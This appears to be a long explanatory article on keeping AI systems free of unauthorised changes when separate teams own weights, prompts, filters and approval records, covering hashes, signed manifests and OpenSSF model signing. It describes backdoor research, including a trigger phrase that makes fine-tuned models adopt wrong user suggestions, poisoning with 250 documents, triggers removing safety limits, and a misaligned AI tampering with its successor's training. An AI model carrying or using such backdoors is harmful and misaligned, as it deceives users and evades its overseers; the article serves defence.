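# Securing AI model integrity when separate teams own the parts

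## What model integrity means and which teams own the parts

A deployed AI system combines a trained model with several other parts. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. The other parts are the written instructions the model receives before each conversation, the documents it can search, the software functions it can call and the filters that screen its input and output. A change to any of these parts or to the model can change what a user gets back, and different teams usually look after them. Model integrity means that the weights and the parts around them are free of secret or unauthorised changes. This definition follows *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The report covers the most advanced models and national security, but the definition applies equally well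 to a retailer's chatbot.

### Integrity, secrecy and good behaviour

Information security separates integrity from confidentiality and availability. *Data Integrity*, a practice guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on who may see information, availability as timely and reliable access to it, and integrity as guarding against its improper modification or destruction. Stealing a copy of a company's model weights breaches confidentiality but not integrity, and an outage breaches availability. Editing one line of a chatbot's instructions without permission breaches integrity, even if the service keeps running and no secret leaks. Banerjee and Aarne think integrity gets too little attention. Companies already work to prevent outages because outages cost revenue, and the research organisation RAND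 has published a framework for keeping weights secret, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for integrity.

Under NIST's *data integrity* glossary entry, data has integrity if nobody has altered it "in an unauthorized manner since it was created, transmitted, or stored". Authorised users can make unauthorised changes too, and Sinclair Community College's *Integrity* page says safeguards should prevent them. An engineer who has the password to a settings file but edits it without the required approval has broken the system's integrity, even if the edit is an improvement.

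An authorised change can therefore do great harm without breaching integrity in this sense. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an official update containing a logic error, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* lists the crash among integrity failures because it uses the word in a wider sense that includes accuracy and correct processing. The narrower sense is more useful for assigning work to teams, because a computer can check whether a file differs from the approved one, while deciding whether the approved file was any good takes testing and judgement, often by different people.

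The opposite case, a tampered model that behaves well, is easy to produce. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small open models, which means training them further on a narrow set of examples. The examples taught the models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of them, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to the user's suggestion. This creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. A model with a working backdoor follows the wrong suggestion nearly every time the phrase is present. Otherwise it answers about 88 per cent of questions correctly, as it did before the tampering, and a tester who does not know the phrase has no reason to type it.

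These were small models on an artificial task, but *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, states that proof-of-concept models that covertly serve one actor's interests can already get past auditors who see only inputs and outputs. *ToxScreen* (2026), however, describes roughly 800 deliberately backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Some deviated widely on tests of truthfulness, and the tampering left models broadly easier to talk out of their safety rules. Ordinary testing will therefore expose some tampered models, but a pass is weak evidence of integrity because whoever installs a backdoor can run the same tests first.

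### Hashes, signatures, provenance and monitoring

The more direct approach is to examine the files. A hash is a short value computed from a file by a fixed procedure, and for practical purposes any change to the file changes the value. Under SHA-256, a widely used procedure, a file that holds only the five letters "hello" has a hash beginning 2cf24dba. Capitalise the first letter and the hash begins 185f8db3. A file of chatbot instructions in which somebody has raised a refund limit from £50 to £500 would give a completely new hash, and so would the same file with one harmless extra space. Comparing hashes therefore shows that a file has changed. To learn how much it changed, or whether for the worse, somebody has to look at it. (Security writers often use "checksum" for the same kind of value.)

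An attacker who can replace a model file may also be able to replace its recorded hash. A digital signature addresses this weakness. The signer uses a private key to compute a value from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed exactly this file. Google, which released a model-signing library with NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer, says signing lets users verify that the model in an application is exactly the one its developers created, provided the training infrastructure was trustworthy. If someone corrupted the model before the developer signed it, the signature will still verify.

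That is why a file's history matters as well as its present state. Provenance is the record of where a component came from and what people did to it. In a separate post, Banerjee describes a model's provenance as signed metadata recording how the model was trained and on what data, with verified checksums at each stage. For a page of instructions, it might be just the author, the previous version and the approver. Provenance matters most for training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Comparing the finished weights with their reference hash will not reveal those documents, because the hash was computed after the documents had already affected the weights.

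Change monitoring means comparing the running system with its approved version and raising an alert when they differ. Banerjee and Aarne ask for periodic checks that the weights in service still match a reference hash. They point out that this doesn't work during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no stable reference. Monitoring also requires a written record of the approved version of every part, not only the weights.

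### A bank's assistant and its eight parts

In this invented example, a bank runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about accounts and fees and can carry out a few simple requests. The bank downloaded the model from another company and serves it on its own machines. Three teams share the work. The platform team stores, serves and updates models for the rest of the bank. The product team builds the application that customers see. The governance team, drawn from risk and compliance, sets rules, approves releases and keeps the evidence. The frequencies in the table are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for such a business.

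| Part | What it does | Owner | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | Platform team | Twice a year |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the units the model reads | Platform team | Only with new weights |
| Serving settings | Fix such things as randomness and maximum answer length | Platform team | Every week or two |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions before each conversation | Product team | Several times a week |
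| Retrieval index | Supplies passages from the bank's own documents | Product team | Every night |
| Tool definitions | List the actions the model may call, such as freezing a card | Product team | About once a month |
| Safety-filter rules | Determine which requests and answers the system blocks | Governance team | Monthly, or the same day after an incident |
| Approval record | Shows who approved which version, and when | Governance team | With every approved change |

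The model has 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, so its weights take up 140 gigabytes, while the system prompt would fit in a short email. The bank replaces the weights twice a year and rebuilds its index every day, so a check designed around the weights covers the part that changes least often.

Seven of the eight parts in the table are components, meaning that they can change the system's output. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses the word similarly, for mechanisms such as system prompts, safety filters and retrieval systems that modify or constrain how a model produces its answers. The eighth part, the approval record, doesn't change the output, but it is included because anyone who can rewrite it can make an unauthorised change to the other seven look approved.

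The boundaries between rows depend partly on who is looking. Neumann and Singh give the example of a content-moderation service, which an outside auditor sees as one component and the company running it sees as a model, several filters, a review queue and some customer-specific layers. They observe that each party typically sees and controls only the parts it manages. If the bank bought its safety filter from such a company, one row of the table would cover several components, any of which could change without the bank's knowledge.

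They also show how parts can go wrong together. In their example, an employee tells a workplace mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the case as a crisis, and the exchange ends with a formal report on file. Nobody tampers with anything, but the parts together turn a momentary complaint into a case file. For the bank, this means that approval has to cover a specific combination of parts. If the governance team reviewed a system prompt with last month's filter rules, it has to review the prompt again with this month's.

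### Doing a task and answering for it

Every row of the table names an owner, but no row covers the assistant as a whole. This matters because doing a task is different from being accountable for it. Several engineers can share the task of rebuilding the retrieval index each night. If the assistant quotes the wrong mortgage rate for a week, the accountable person is whoever must explain this to the bank's board, even if that person has never worked on the index. A component owner, the team that maintains one part and its checks, can do everything asked of it and still be unable to tell whether the eight parts together are the ones the bank approved.

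US federal practice builds this distinction into the role of NIST's *authorizing official*, who has the power to take formal responsibility for running a system if the risk is acceptable. The authorisation step of NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* is meant to provide accountability by requiring a senior official to decide whether that risk is acceptable. The official doesn't need to compute hashes but does need the power to refuse, because a person who must answer for a system but cannot stop its release is only nominally accountable. At the bank, one named person answers for the integrity of the whole assistant and has the authority to act. Companies can place that person in any of several parts of the organisation.

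### Who might alter the system

Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker. They consider nation-states the most likely, given their budgets and their record of operations against nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. They rate insiders as moderately likely. These are employees with legitimate access who might be foreign recruits, ideologues or people with a grievance. Senior executives particularly concern them, because an executive can often override security controls and influence the review that should catch tampering. They think terrorist organisations are also moderately likely to try, but less likely than states to succeed. The fourth kind is a misaligned AI agent, an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend, which might, for example, interfere with the training of its successor. Writing in 2026, they thought models probably couldn't do this yet but might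 soon be able to. They leave out ordinary criminals because they think stealing data or demanding ransom pays better.

This list covers only adversaries, so it omits careless employees, whom the bank will probably encounter more often than any foreign intelligence service. For example, a product engineer might correct the live system prompt, accidentally break a rule about overdraft fees, and tell nobody. Schneier on Security recounts that Facebook's global outage in 2021 began with a single mistaken command that automated checks missed. Comparing hashes will flag the engineer's edit as readily as a spy's, because the comparison doesn't depend on motive.

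Banerjee and Aarne put poisoned training data first among the methods of attack. Outsiders can plant malicious text on public websites in the hope that a developer will collect it, while insiders can reach the smaller private datasets that developers use late in training. The evidence for deliberate real-world attacks of this kind is thin. Their main example is Pliny the Liberator, a jailbreaker who they say backdoored DeepSeek R1 by planting text in public code repositories in 2025. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. In his own earlier post, Banerjee instead described an accidental case, in which Grok 4 had trained on so many of Pliny's posts that typing "!Pliny" removed its safety limits. He wrote then that he knew of no evidence that Pliny was secretly poisoning repositories.

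Banerjee and Aarne discuss hashes mainly as a defence against a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the legitimate weights. As Banerjee notes, a swap bypasses every protection on the training data. He and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and regularly comparing the weights with a reference hash. They mention a swapped system prompt as a threat only in a footnote, where they remark that a malicious prompt could carry the trigger for a backdoor, although their proposals for government standards do include proof of which system prompt is in use. This emphasis on weights suits a frontier developer, whose weights are the main target. It suits the bank less, because the weights are only one of eight rows in its table and an attacker needs no machine learning skill to rewrite the prompt.

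### Training a model, downloading one, or renting one

A frontier developer that trains its own models divides the parts differently. It has teams for data collection, training and later adjustment, and it can start the provenance record at the first document. Banerjee and Aarne would like that record to include a snapshot of each training step, with the weights, data batch and random seeds, though they concede that storing all this would probably be impractical. The developer also faces risks that the bank does not, because its own staff can reach the training data.

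Most organisations come in after the general model has been trained. Google describes at least three stages in building an application: one group trains a large general model, a separate team fine-tunes it for a task, and the result goes into a product. Each stage usually involves a different team and sometimes a different company. *SpecGuard* (2026) cites these handoffs as a reason backdoors are a more serious threat in language models. A company that downloads weights, as the bank did, can hash the files and check the publisher's signature on arrival, but it has to trust the publisher about the training. If the company then fine-tunes the model, the weights change and no longer match the publisher's signature, so it has to sign its own version, and only its platform team can vouch for what changed.

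A company that rents a model through another firm's online service never holds the weights, so it cannot hash them. It still owns its system prompt, documents and tool definitions, and can check those as thoroughly as the bank can. It relies on what the provider chooses to disclose about the weights, the tokenizer and many of the serving settings. Banerjee and Aarne propose that providers should prove to users which model version and system prompt they are interacting with. Without such proof, the company's record for the parts it doesn't control can contain little more than the version name the provider gave it.

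## Why simple integrity checks stall between teams

### An edit that every check missed

In a hypothetical example, a bank's assistant can freeze a customer's card, and its system prompt requires it to ask for a date of birth first. Customers complain that it asks twice, so a product engineer uses the prompt's admin page to add an instruction to skip the question if the customer has already answered it. The new prompt goes live within a minute. The model can't always distinguish a customer who has answered from someone who only claims to have, so a stranger who types "I gave you that already" can now sometimes get a customer's card frozen.

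That night, all three teams' checks give correct results, even though the assistant is no longer the one the bank approved. The platform team's automatic job hashes the weights and finds a match. The product team's test questions, which are about fees and opening hours, all pass. The governance team's dashboard shows a valid approval for last month's version.

Adding the prompt to the nightly check would take a programmer a few minutes if everything were in one place. But the product team's application stores the prompt in its own database and sends it to the model with every request, so the platform team would need permission to read that database. It would also need a reference hash from governance, which decides what text is approved. And someone has to decide whether the assistant keeps running when the hashes differ. The change therefore requires three agreements, and no one is responsible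 for arranging them.

### What each team can see and stop

In *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar and Lewis (2021) report similar gaps from interviews with 45 people at 28 organisations that build products around machine learning models. Interviewees at five organisations said that the model team's responsibility ends once it has delivered a model and tested its accuracy. At five others, the product team had no plan for testing the finished product or tested it only ad hoc. The interviews therefore don't show two teams at one company leaving the same gap, but at several companies the researchers could interview only one person, who could describe only one side. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data from their products once people were using them.

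Collecting and interpreting such data takes more than one team. Eken, Pallewatta and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* that monitoring a model requires both the operations staff who run the machines and the data scientists who know what the model should be doing, and that these groups differ in vocabulary and habits. Their review draws on 150 peer-reviewed and 48 other sources about MLOps, the practice of putting machine learning models into service and keeping them running. Much of the non-academic material comes from companies that sell MLOps platforms, so it is better evidence of what practitioners recommend than of what works.

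A team may not know who depends on its part. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (Shivashankar, Al Hajj and Martini, 2025), a review of 124 papers, lists "undeclared consumers", programs that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge, among the things that make these systems hard to maintain. If the bank's fraud team had started counting card freezes as a warning sign without telling anyone, the engineer's edit would have distorted its figures too, and nobody would have thought to tell the team.

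Access rules that protect secrets make these gaps harder to close. The platform team lets very few people near the weights, because a stolen copy would be a serious loss. The product team restricts its database because it holds customers' conversations as well as the prompts. Both rules are sensible, but together they prevent either team from checking the other's part. The product team could compute the prompt's hash and share only that, but then the platform team would have to trust that the hash matches the prompt actually running. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined 50 earlier studies covering 947 interviews and 3,811 survey responses. Ten of the 50 report that internal security and privacy policies restrict access to data.

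The teams also use the same words for different things. At the bank, the product team uses "version" to mean a release of the app, the platform team uses it to mean a set of weights, and governance uses it to mean an entry in the approval record. A product engineer calls a change "approved" when a colleague has read it, the platform team when the automatic tests have passed, and governance when a risk officer has signed. All three could truthfully say that the approved version is running while meaning different things. Nahar and Lewis found the same problem with "performance", which data scientists may use for the accuracy of a model's predictions and many software engineers take to mean its speed. They also heard complaints at five organisations that data scientists kept no version history for data and models. Without that history, teams have no agreed earlier version to compare with.

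Different release schedules would cause trouble even if everyone agreed on terminology. Suppose the product team edits the prompt three times a week and governance reviews the assistant once a month. The next edit replaces the approved combination after about two days, and for the rest of the month the assistant runs on text that governance hasn't read. A check against the monthly approval would raise alerts on most days, and the people receiving them would soon learn to ignore them. In interviews by Nahar and Lewis, people at six organisations said that tangled responsibilities and differences in pace and process made teams hard to synchronise.

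Suppose, finally, that the platform team does notice the engineer's edit. It can stop serving the model, which takes the whole assistant offline over one sentence, or it can send the product team a message. Whoever orders the shutdown will have to explain an outage to the bank's executives while the harm from the sentence is still hypothetical. The platform team will more likely send a message, which the product team is free to leave until next week. Interviewees at two of the organisations that Nahar and Lewis studied described the same weakness. Other teams changed shared data without warning, and the interviewees had too little bargaining power to set any conditions.

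### Who pays and who benefits

Even a team that could take part may have no reason to. In an invented example, a company expects to lose $100,000 a year to unauthorised changes in its AI system. The product team bears $80,000 of this, because it deals with the complaints and loses the customers. The platform team bears $15,000 and governance $5,000. A control would prevent the whole loss, but only if all three teams adopt it, at a cost of $20,000 a year each.

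| | Product | Platform | Governance | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss without the control | $80,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of taking part | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Net gain if all three take part | $60,000 | −$5,000 | −$15,000 | $40,000 |

The company should adopt the control, since it would spend $60,000 to avoid losing $100,000. But the platform team would spend $20,000 to avoid losing $15,000, and governance would spend the same to avoid losing $5,000. If either refuses, the control fails. If the product team went ahead alone, it would spend $20,000 and still lose $80,000. Promises from the other two teams wouldn't help much, because even if governance were sure that both would adopt the control, it would still be $15,000 better off staying out.

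A more serious threat makes little difference. The company breaks even on the control when its expected loss reaches $60,000, but with these shares the platform team breaks even only at about $133,000 and governance only at $400,000. Between $60,000 and $400,000, the company would gain from the control while at least one team would lose. If each team bore a third of the loss, all three would each gain about $13,300 from the original control.

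The product team could pay the others to join. Giving the platform team $5,000 and governance $15,000 would cover their net costs and leave the product team $40,000 ahead. But departments seldom transfer money this way, and the product team would have to convince two other managers of a loss that hasn't happened yet.

A central budget avoids this problem. If head office pays the $60,000, the product team gains $80,000, the platform team $15,000 and governance $5,000, so each has a reason to cooperate. The company still gains $40,000, because the work still costs $60,000. Head office can recover the money by charging every team $20,000 whether or not it takes part, and each team is still better off taking part. Charging only the teams that take part would bring back the original problem.

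A mandate, an order from the top that all three must adopt the control, also secures the $40,000 in theory. But it leaves the platform team and governance worse off, so each has a reason to comply as cheaply as possible. Suppose governance spends $2,000 on signing forms without reading them, and the control fails because of it. The company has then spent $42,000 and still expects to lose $100,000, which is worse than having no control. A mandate therefore needs someone to check the work as well as the paperwork.

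Real cases have some of the same features, though nobody has quantified them this way. One interviewee told Nahar and Lewis that a data warehouse team would not supply data for an internal project because it was hard to measure what the project added to profits. Supplying the data would have burdened the warehouse team and benefited others. Banerjee and Aarne see a similar shortfall across whole companies. They doubt that market incentives alone will fund the research and engineering that AI integrity needs, and they want government to make up the difference.

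### Companies that sign but seldom verify

Software signing is the closest comparison that has real data, because a signature is useful only when somebody else, often in another team or company, checks it. *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (Kalu, Singla and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 18 experienced security practitioners at 13 organisations about where they sign software and where they check signatures.

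All 18 interviewees said their organisation signs its finished product. Fourteen said their team requires its own developers to sign each change to the source code, though three of them called this optional. Far fewer described checking signatures. Only four described rigorous checks on the source code's signatures before the code is turned into a working program, and only two, both at the same organisation, said anyone checks the resulting program's signature before it goes into service. Three said they check signatures on components from outside suppliers. One interviewee whose whole team signs its changes said, "If somebody stopped signing their commits, I don't think much would really happen."

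This pattern is consistent with team boundaries being the obstacle. A team can sign its own work without asking anybody. To check another team's work, it needs that team's public key, a rule for what happens when the check fails, and the authority to enforce that rule. One interviewee recalled that earlier teams' signing had been of little use, partly because of how they made the public key available. Another described signed components going into assemblies, and assemblies into packages, and asked, "what are you really signing, and at what level?" The bank has the same problem when it hashes only the weights but calls the whole assistant verified.

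Many interviewees relied on code review, vulnerability scans and tests instead of checking signatures, and some pointed out that a valid signature from a stranger gives no reason to trust the stranger. A team that reads every change carefully may lose little by ignoring the signature. That argument is weaker for the bank's engineer, who changed the prompt through an admin page where no colleague had to read the change first.

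Interviewees also described weak incentives. One supplier of signed software knew of no customer who verified the signatures, and said few customers were excited about signing at all. Two people, both at companies whose products are unrelated to security, cited a lack of incentive from management. Four had seen companies treat signing as a formality to satisfy a regulator, a customer or an internal rule, much like the $2,000 of unread forms in the invented example.

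The clearest case of authority at work came from an interviewee whose company signs its programs largely because operating systems would otherwise block them. That block can be automatic, and it does not depend on the company's internal budgets. Government rules had a less direct effect. Nine interviewees said that standards and regulations had influenced their organisations' security practices, such as keeping lists of the components in their software, which a company can do without stopping any release. Only two of the nine connected this influence with signing.

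The interviewees were unusually well informed. Six were on the organising committee of a cloud-computing conference, and the researchers found the rest through recommendations and their own contacts. Many worked for companies that sell security products. Less specialised companies probably verify no more than these do, but 18 interviews can't establish how common the interviewees' experiences are.

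### Tools, lost time and low perceived threat

At least three things other than team boundaries could explain why simple integrity checks stall. The tools might be too immature, the checks might take too much working time, or companies might reasonably think the threat is small.

Kalu and colleagues' interview counts can't settle whether the tools are mainly to blame, because the totals depend heavily on how obstacles are labelled. The study sorts the obstacles interviewees raised into technical, organisational and human ones. Adding up the people who raised each obstacle gives 28 mentions for the technical group, 12 for the organisational and 9 for the human, with some people counted more than once. The most common obstacle was managing cryptographic keys, which ten people raised. But the technical group also includes six people who complained that nobody verifies signatures, and the reported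 causes were mostly that firms sign to tick a box and that customers take no interest. Moving those six to the organisational group leaves 22 technical mentions and 27 for the other two groups combined. The totals also exclude two technical obstacles that the researchers put in an appendix.

A better test is whether people start verifying once the tools improve. Sigstore, a free signing tool, lets developers sign with an existing login, such as a GitHub account, instead of looking after a long-lived private key. This removes much of the most common complaint. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 17 practitioners, 13 of them at organisations that use Sigstore. Eight praised its ease of use, and one said that signing and verifying take one command each. The details of the interviewees match those in the earlier study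 so closely that these appear to be the same interviews with one person left out. If so, this isn't independent confirmation, but it does allow a comparison within one group. Most of these people had access to a tool that makes verification easy, but few of them verified, so ease of use was evidently not enough.

The tools still fall short in ways a bank would notice. Six people had trouble with Sigstore's public log of signatures, five of them because it could expose information about their company's software. Three wanted to use the log on systems cut off from the internet. Four ran into limits on how many signatures they could make in a given time. One interviewee considered the tool unsuitable for regulated organisations. The four people at organisations that had not adopted Sigstore mostly gave organisational reasons, such as a policy on open-source software or an in-house tool already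 in place. Such reasons can be rational. One of the four defended their company's extreme scrutiny of outside code as a sensible precaution against the kind of attack that signing is meant to prevent.

The wider machine learning literature also gives some support to the explanation that teams lack tools. Of the 50 studies that Nahar and colleagues combined, 19 report that teams lack tools and technical support for developing models. Fifteen report that teams think seriously about monitoring only after launch, 11 that teams are badly prepared for working across disciplines, and 8 that organisations offer too few incentives or resources for qualities such as fairness, security and safety. These counts don't measure how severe each problem is, and studies that didn't cover incentives couldn't report problems with them. In their closing discussion, the researchers remark that practitioners often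 regard organisational and team problems as among the hardest to overcome. Missing tools may therefore be the more common complaint, while organisational problems may be harder to fix. The 50 studies include the 2021 interviews by Nahar and Lewis, so those interviews shouldn't be counted again as separate evidence.

Of the rival explanations, lost working time has the least direct evidence. Engineers often say that security slows them down, including some of these interviewees. One told Kalu and colleagues that it had taken significant engineering effort to set up signing for hundreds of software packages a day. *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), a study from the semiconductor industry, notes that extra communication duties can draw effort away from development. But these accounts describe effort and don't compare a team's output before and after it adopted a check.

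At one gigabyte a second, hashing the bank's 140 gigabytes of weights takes less than two and a half minutes. The longer delay comes from human review. If the product team makes three prompt edits a week and a single reviewer needs two working days for each, a week's edits take six working days to review and the queue never clears. A product team that objects to this delay has a good argument for faster approval of small edits, but not for leaving the prompt out of the nightly hash check, which delays nobody unless it finds a difference.

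Kalu and colleagues asked interviewees about past failures in the software supply chain. Nine described vulnerabilities, five described accidents and four described deliberate attacks. Companies nearly always fixed the immediate fault, but only one of these experiences, a vulnerability rather than an attack, led a company to change how it signs software. This is evidence against the idea that companies are only waiting for proof of danger before they take signing seriously, though it is rough evidence because some of the attacks may have had nothing to do with signatures. Doubts about signing don't fully explain the neglect either, since ten of the 18 interviewees thought signing alone was strong enough to establish where software came from, yet most organisations didn't check the signatures.

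Kalu and colleagues found no significant effect of an organisation's size on where it signs. This counts against team boundaries as an obstacle to signing, because large organisations have more of them and so should sign less consistently. However, only people from large organisations, four in all, reported difficulty making the signing process work across the company. One had spoken that same day to "three different teams with three different processes". The researchers suspect that coordination is the reason for this difference. The sample covered only 13 organisations, so both findings are tentative.

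The signing interviews suggest that some settings need better tools, that tools alone are not enough in most, and that experience of attacks does little by itself. Applying this to AI integrity requires an inference, because Kalu and colleagues asked about ordinary software, and in 2021, when few products had a system prompt to tamper with, Nahar and Lewis asked machine learning teams about working together. Low perceived threat is also a more plausible explanation for AI than for ordinary software, because there is little evidence of deliberate attacks. In the invented example, a manager could put the expected loss below $60,000 and therefore reject the control on the company's behalf, and it would be hard to prove that manager wrong.

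The bank could find out cheaply which explanation applies. Head office could pay for a week of the platform team's time, supply a working script, and ask the team to add the system prompt to the nightly check. If the check covers the prompt a month later, the obstacle was money or tools. If the team is still waiting for permission to read the product team's database, more money or a better script won't help.

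## Recording and signing the approved version

Even if the product team lets the platform team read its database, the nightly check can't cover the system prompt, because the platform team has nothing to compare it with. Governance approved last month's assistant, but nobody kept the exact text of the prompt it used at the time. The bank first needs a release manifest, a signed list of every component in an approved version, with each component's hash, owner and approval.

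### From inventory to stored manifest

The first job is to list every part that can change the assistant's output. Following one customer's question through the system and recording every file, setting and service that handles it works better than asking each team to list its parts from memory, which leaves out the parts no team thinks about. At the bank, this turns up the seven components already in its table and probably some others. TechRadar's *Five questions to test whether an AI stack is truly under your control*, an opinion piece by a company founder, adds the program that runs the model, its software libraries and its drivers. The file format belongs on the list too, because Google warns that an attacker can exploit some formats to hide working code inside a saved model.

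The trace may also show that a part has no owner. Many models come with a chat template, a short file that determines how the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the customer's question are combined into one text. Suppose the platform team downloaded the template with the weights, and a product engineer later edited it to fix a formatting fault. Each team now assumes that the other looks after it. The bank has to assign an owner before going further, because otherwise nobody can sign for the template. Here the platform team takes ownership and files the template with the tokenizer.

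Each owner then saves an exact copy of its parts that will not change. The weights are already a folder of files, so the platform team only has to number the folder and stop people writing to it. The admin page overwrites the old prompt whenever somebody saves a new one, so the product team has to export the text to a numbered file and make the application load the prompt by that number. A label such as "latest" won't work because it may later refer to a different text.

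Before hashing, the teams have to agree on exactly what they hash. Serving settings of "randomness 0.2, maximum length 800" mean the same in either order, but the two orders give different hashes. If a program writes its settings in no fixed order, an unchanged configuration could raise an alert every night. The usual remedy is a canonical form, an agreed way of writing the content that always produces the same bytes, such as listing the settings alphabetically with no extra spaces.

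A small program can then gather the hashes into the manifest, a text file of a few kilobytes. Each team checks the lines for its own parts and signs the whole file. Because the manifest contains only hashes, no team needs access to another's files, but each must trust the hashes the others report.

Finally, the bank stores the signed manifest where none of the three teams can rewrite it. Signatures stop a platform engineer from forging a manifest, but not from deleting the newest one so that an older manifest with valid signatures appears current. Governance shouldn't run the store either, because it contributes the filter rules. Internal audit or a central security department could run it, using storage that prevents files from being overwritten or deleted for a set number of years.

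### What a bill of materials adds

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. An AI bill of materials adds models and data, so it covers items such as the base model, the training datasets, their licences and the software libraries. The bank can use a manifest to check whether the file on its server is the approved file, and a bill of materials to see what went into that file.

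The difference matters if, for example, a security firm reports that somebody has tampered with a popular base model, and the bank needs to find out which of its 30 AI applications use it. Searching the manifests for the tampered file's hash would find only the applications that use the file unchanged, because any fine-tuned copy has a different hash. Searching the bills of materials would also find the applications built on fine-tuned copies, as long as their owners recorded the base model.

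A publisher's name is a poor substitute for that record. *Models Don't Have Passports*, a paper from Cisco, points out that some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models derive from the Chinese company Alibaba's weights, according to public documentation, and others from Meta's or NVIDIA's own. A company that recorded only "NVIDIA Nemotron" could not tell from that whose weights its model derived from.

TechRadar argues that a bill of materials is useful only if it leads to verification and action, and dismisses a long list with no decision rights as "documentation, not control". The bank can easily link each bill of materials to verification by listing its hash in the manifest. It should still keep the two documents separate, because a program will check the manifest every night while people will search the bill of materials only occasionally. The hash shows only that nobody has altered the declared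 ingredients since the owner wrote them down, and the owner may have got them wrong.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

For the model's own files, the bank can use an existing format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets with one signature.

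Under OMS, the signing program computes a hash for each file in the model's folder, lists the files with their hashes, and puts a single signature over the whole list. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why two alternatives work badly. If the signer treats the whole folder as one block, a user who needs only two of the files must download and check everything. If the signer signs each file separately, somebody can combine a tokenizer from one release with weights from another, and every signature will still verify.

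The program writes this list as an in-toto statement, a standard format for tying files to claims about them. Here the only claim is that each file has a certain hash, but the format can hold more, such as a description of the model. The program then signs the statement and puts the statement and signature in an envelope, using a format called the Dead Simple Signing Envelope. A Sigstore bundle wraps the envelope and adds what a verifier needs to check the signature: a public key or a certificate and, for signatures made through Sigstore, an entry from Sigstore's public log. The program saves the bundle as a single file beside the model and leaves the model's own files unchanged.

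To verify a model, the verifier checks who signed the list of file hashes, confirms that the signature matches the list, then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the list. In a Red Hat demonstration using a small IBM model, the demonstrator signs the model folder, verifies it successfully, and then deletes one configuration file. The next verification fails with a signature mismatch, although the weights are unchanged.

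A team can sign with a long-lived key or by identity. A thief who copies a long-lived key can sign malicious files until somebody notices. With identity signing, which Sigstore offers, a certificate authority issues a short-lived certificate that ties an engineer's ordinary login to a fresh key. The log records when the engineer signed, so others can still verify the signature after the certificate expires. There is no long-lived key to steal, but anyone who takes over the engineer's account can sign as that engineer. Maruseac and colleagues say that companies can run a private Sigstore instance, which would suit a bank that doesn't want a public log of its releases. An unattended job has nobody to log in, so it needs a machine account or a key in protected hardware.

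Whichever method the signer chose, the verifier has to specify whose signature to expect. It also matters where the verifier gets the key. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used OMS to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Customers who follow NVIDIA's instructions fetch the model, the signature and the certificate from the same service. An attacker who controlled that service could replace all three, so the bank should obtain the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep its own copy.

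### What each maturity level asks of other teams

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, sorts model signing into three levels of maturity and describes what the signatures cover at each level. The last column of the table applies this to the bank and shows what its platform team would need from everyone else.

| Level | What the signatures cover | What the platform team needs from others |
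|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | One model, treated as a sealed file and tied to its creator's identity | Anyone who uses the model must know which signer to expect |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | The model and its links to the models and other parts it depends on | Every team or supplier upstream must sign what it hands over |
| 3. Structured attestations, provenance and policy integration | Signed statements about how people built the model, its properties and its compliance with rules | Testers must sign their results, and governance must write rules that a program can apply |

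The platform team could reach level 1 almost alone, but level 2 depends on other people, and the chain breaks at the first supplier that doesn't sign. CoSAI expects this to happen often and wants systems to fall back on whatever partial checks remain. Companies should also record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk, according to the account of joint Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced the guidance, which the two companies published in October 2026 and which covers open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download.

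Level 3 requires the most work from governance, which has to turn requirements such as "reasonable answers about fees" into rules a program can apply. For example, a rule could require the manifest to come with a result of at least 98 per cent on the fee questions, signed by the test team within the past 30 days. Somebody in governance has to choose the 98 per cent threshold and defend it.

### Writing ownership into the keys

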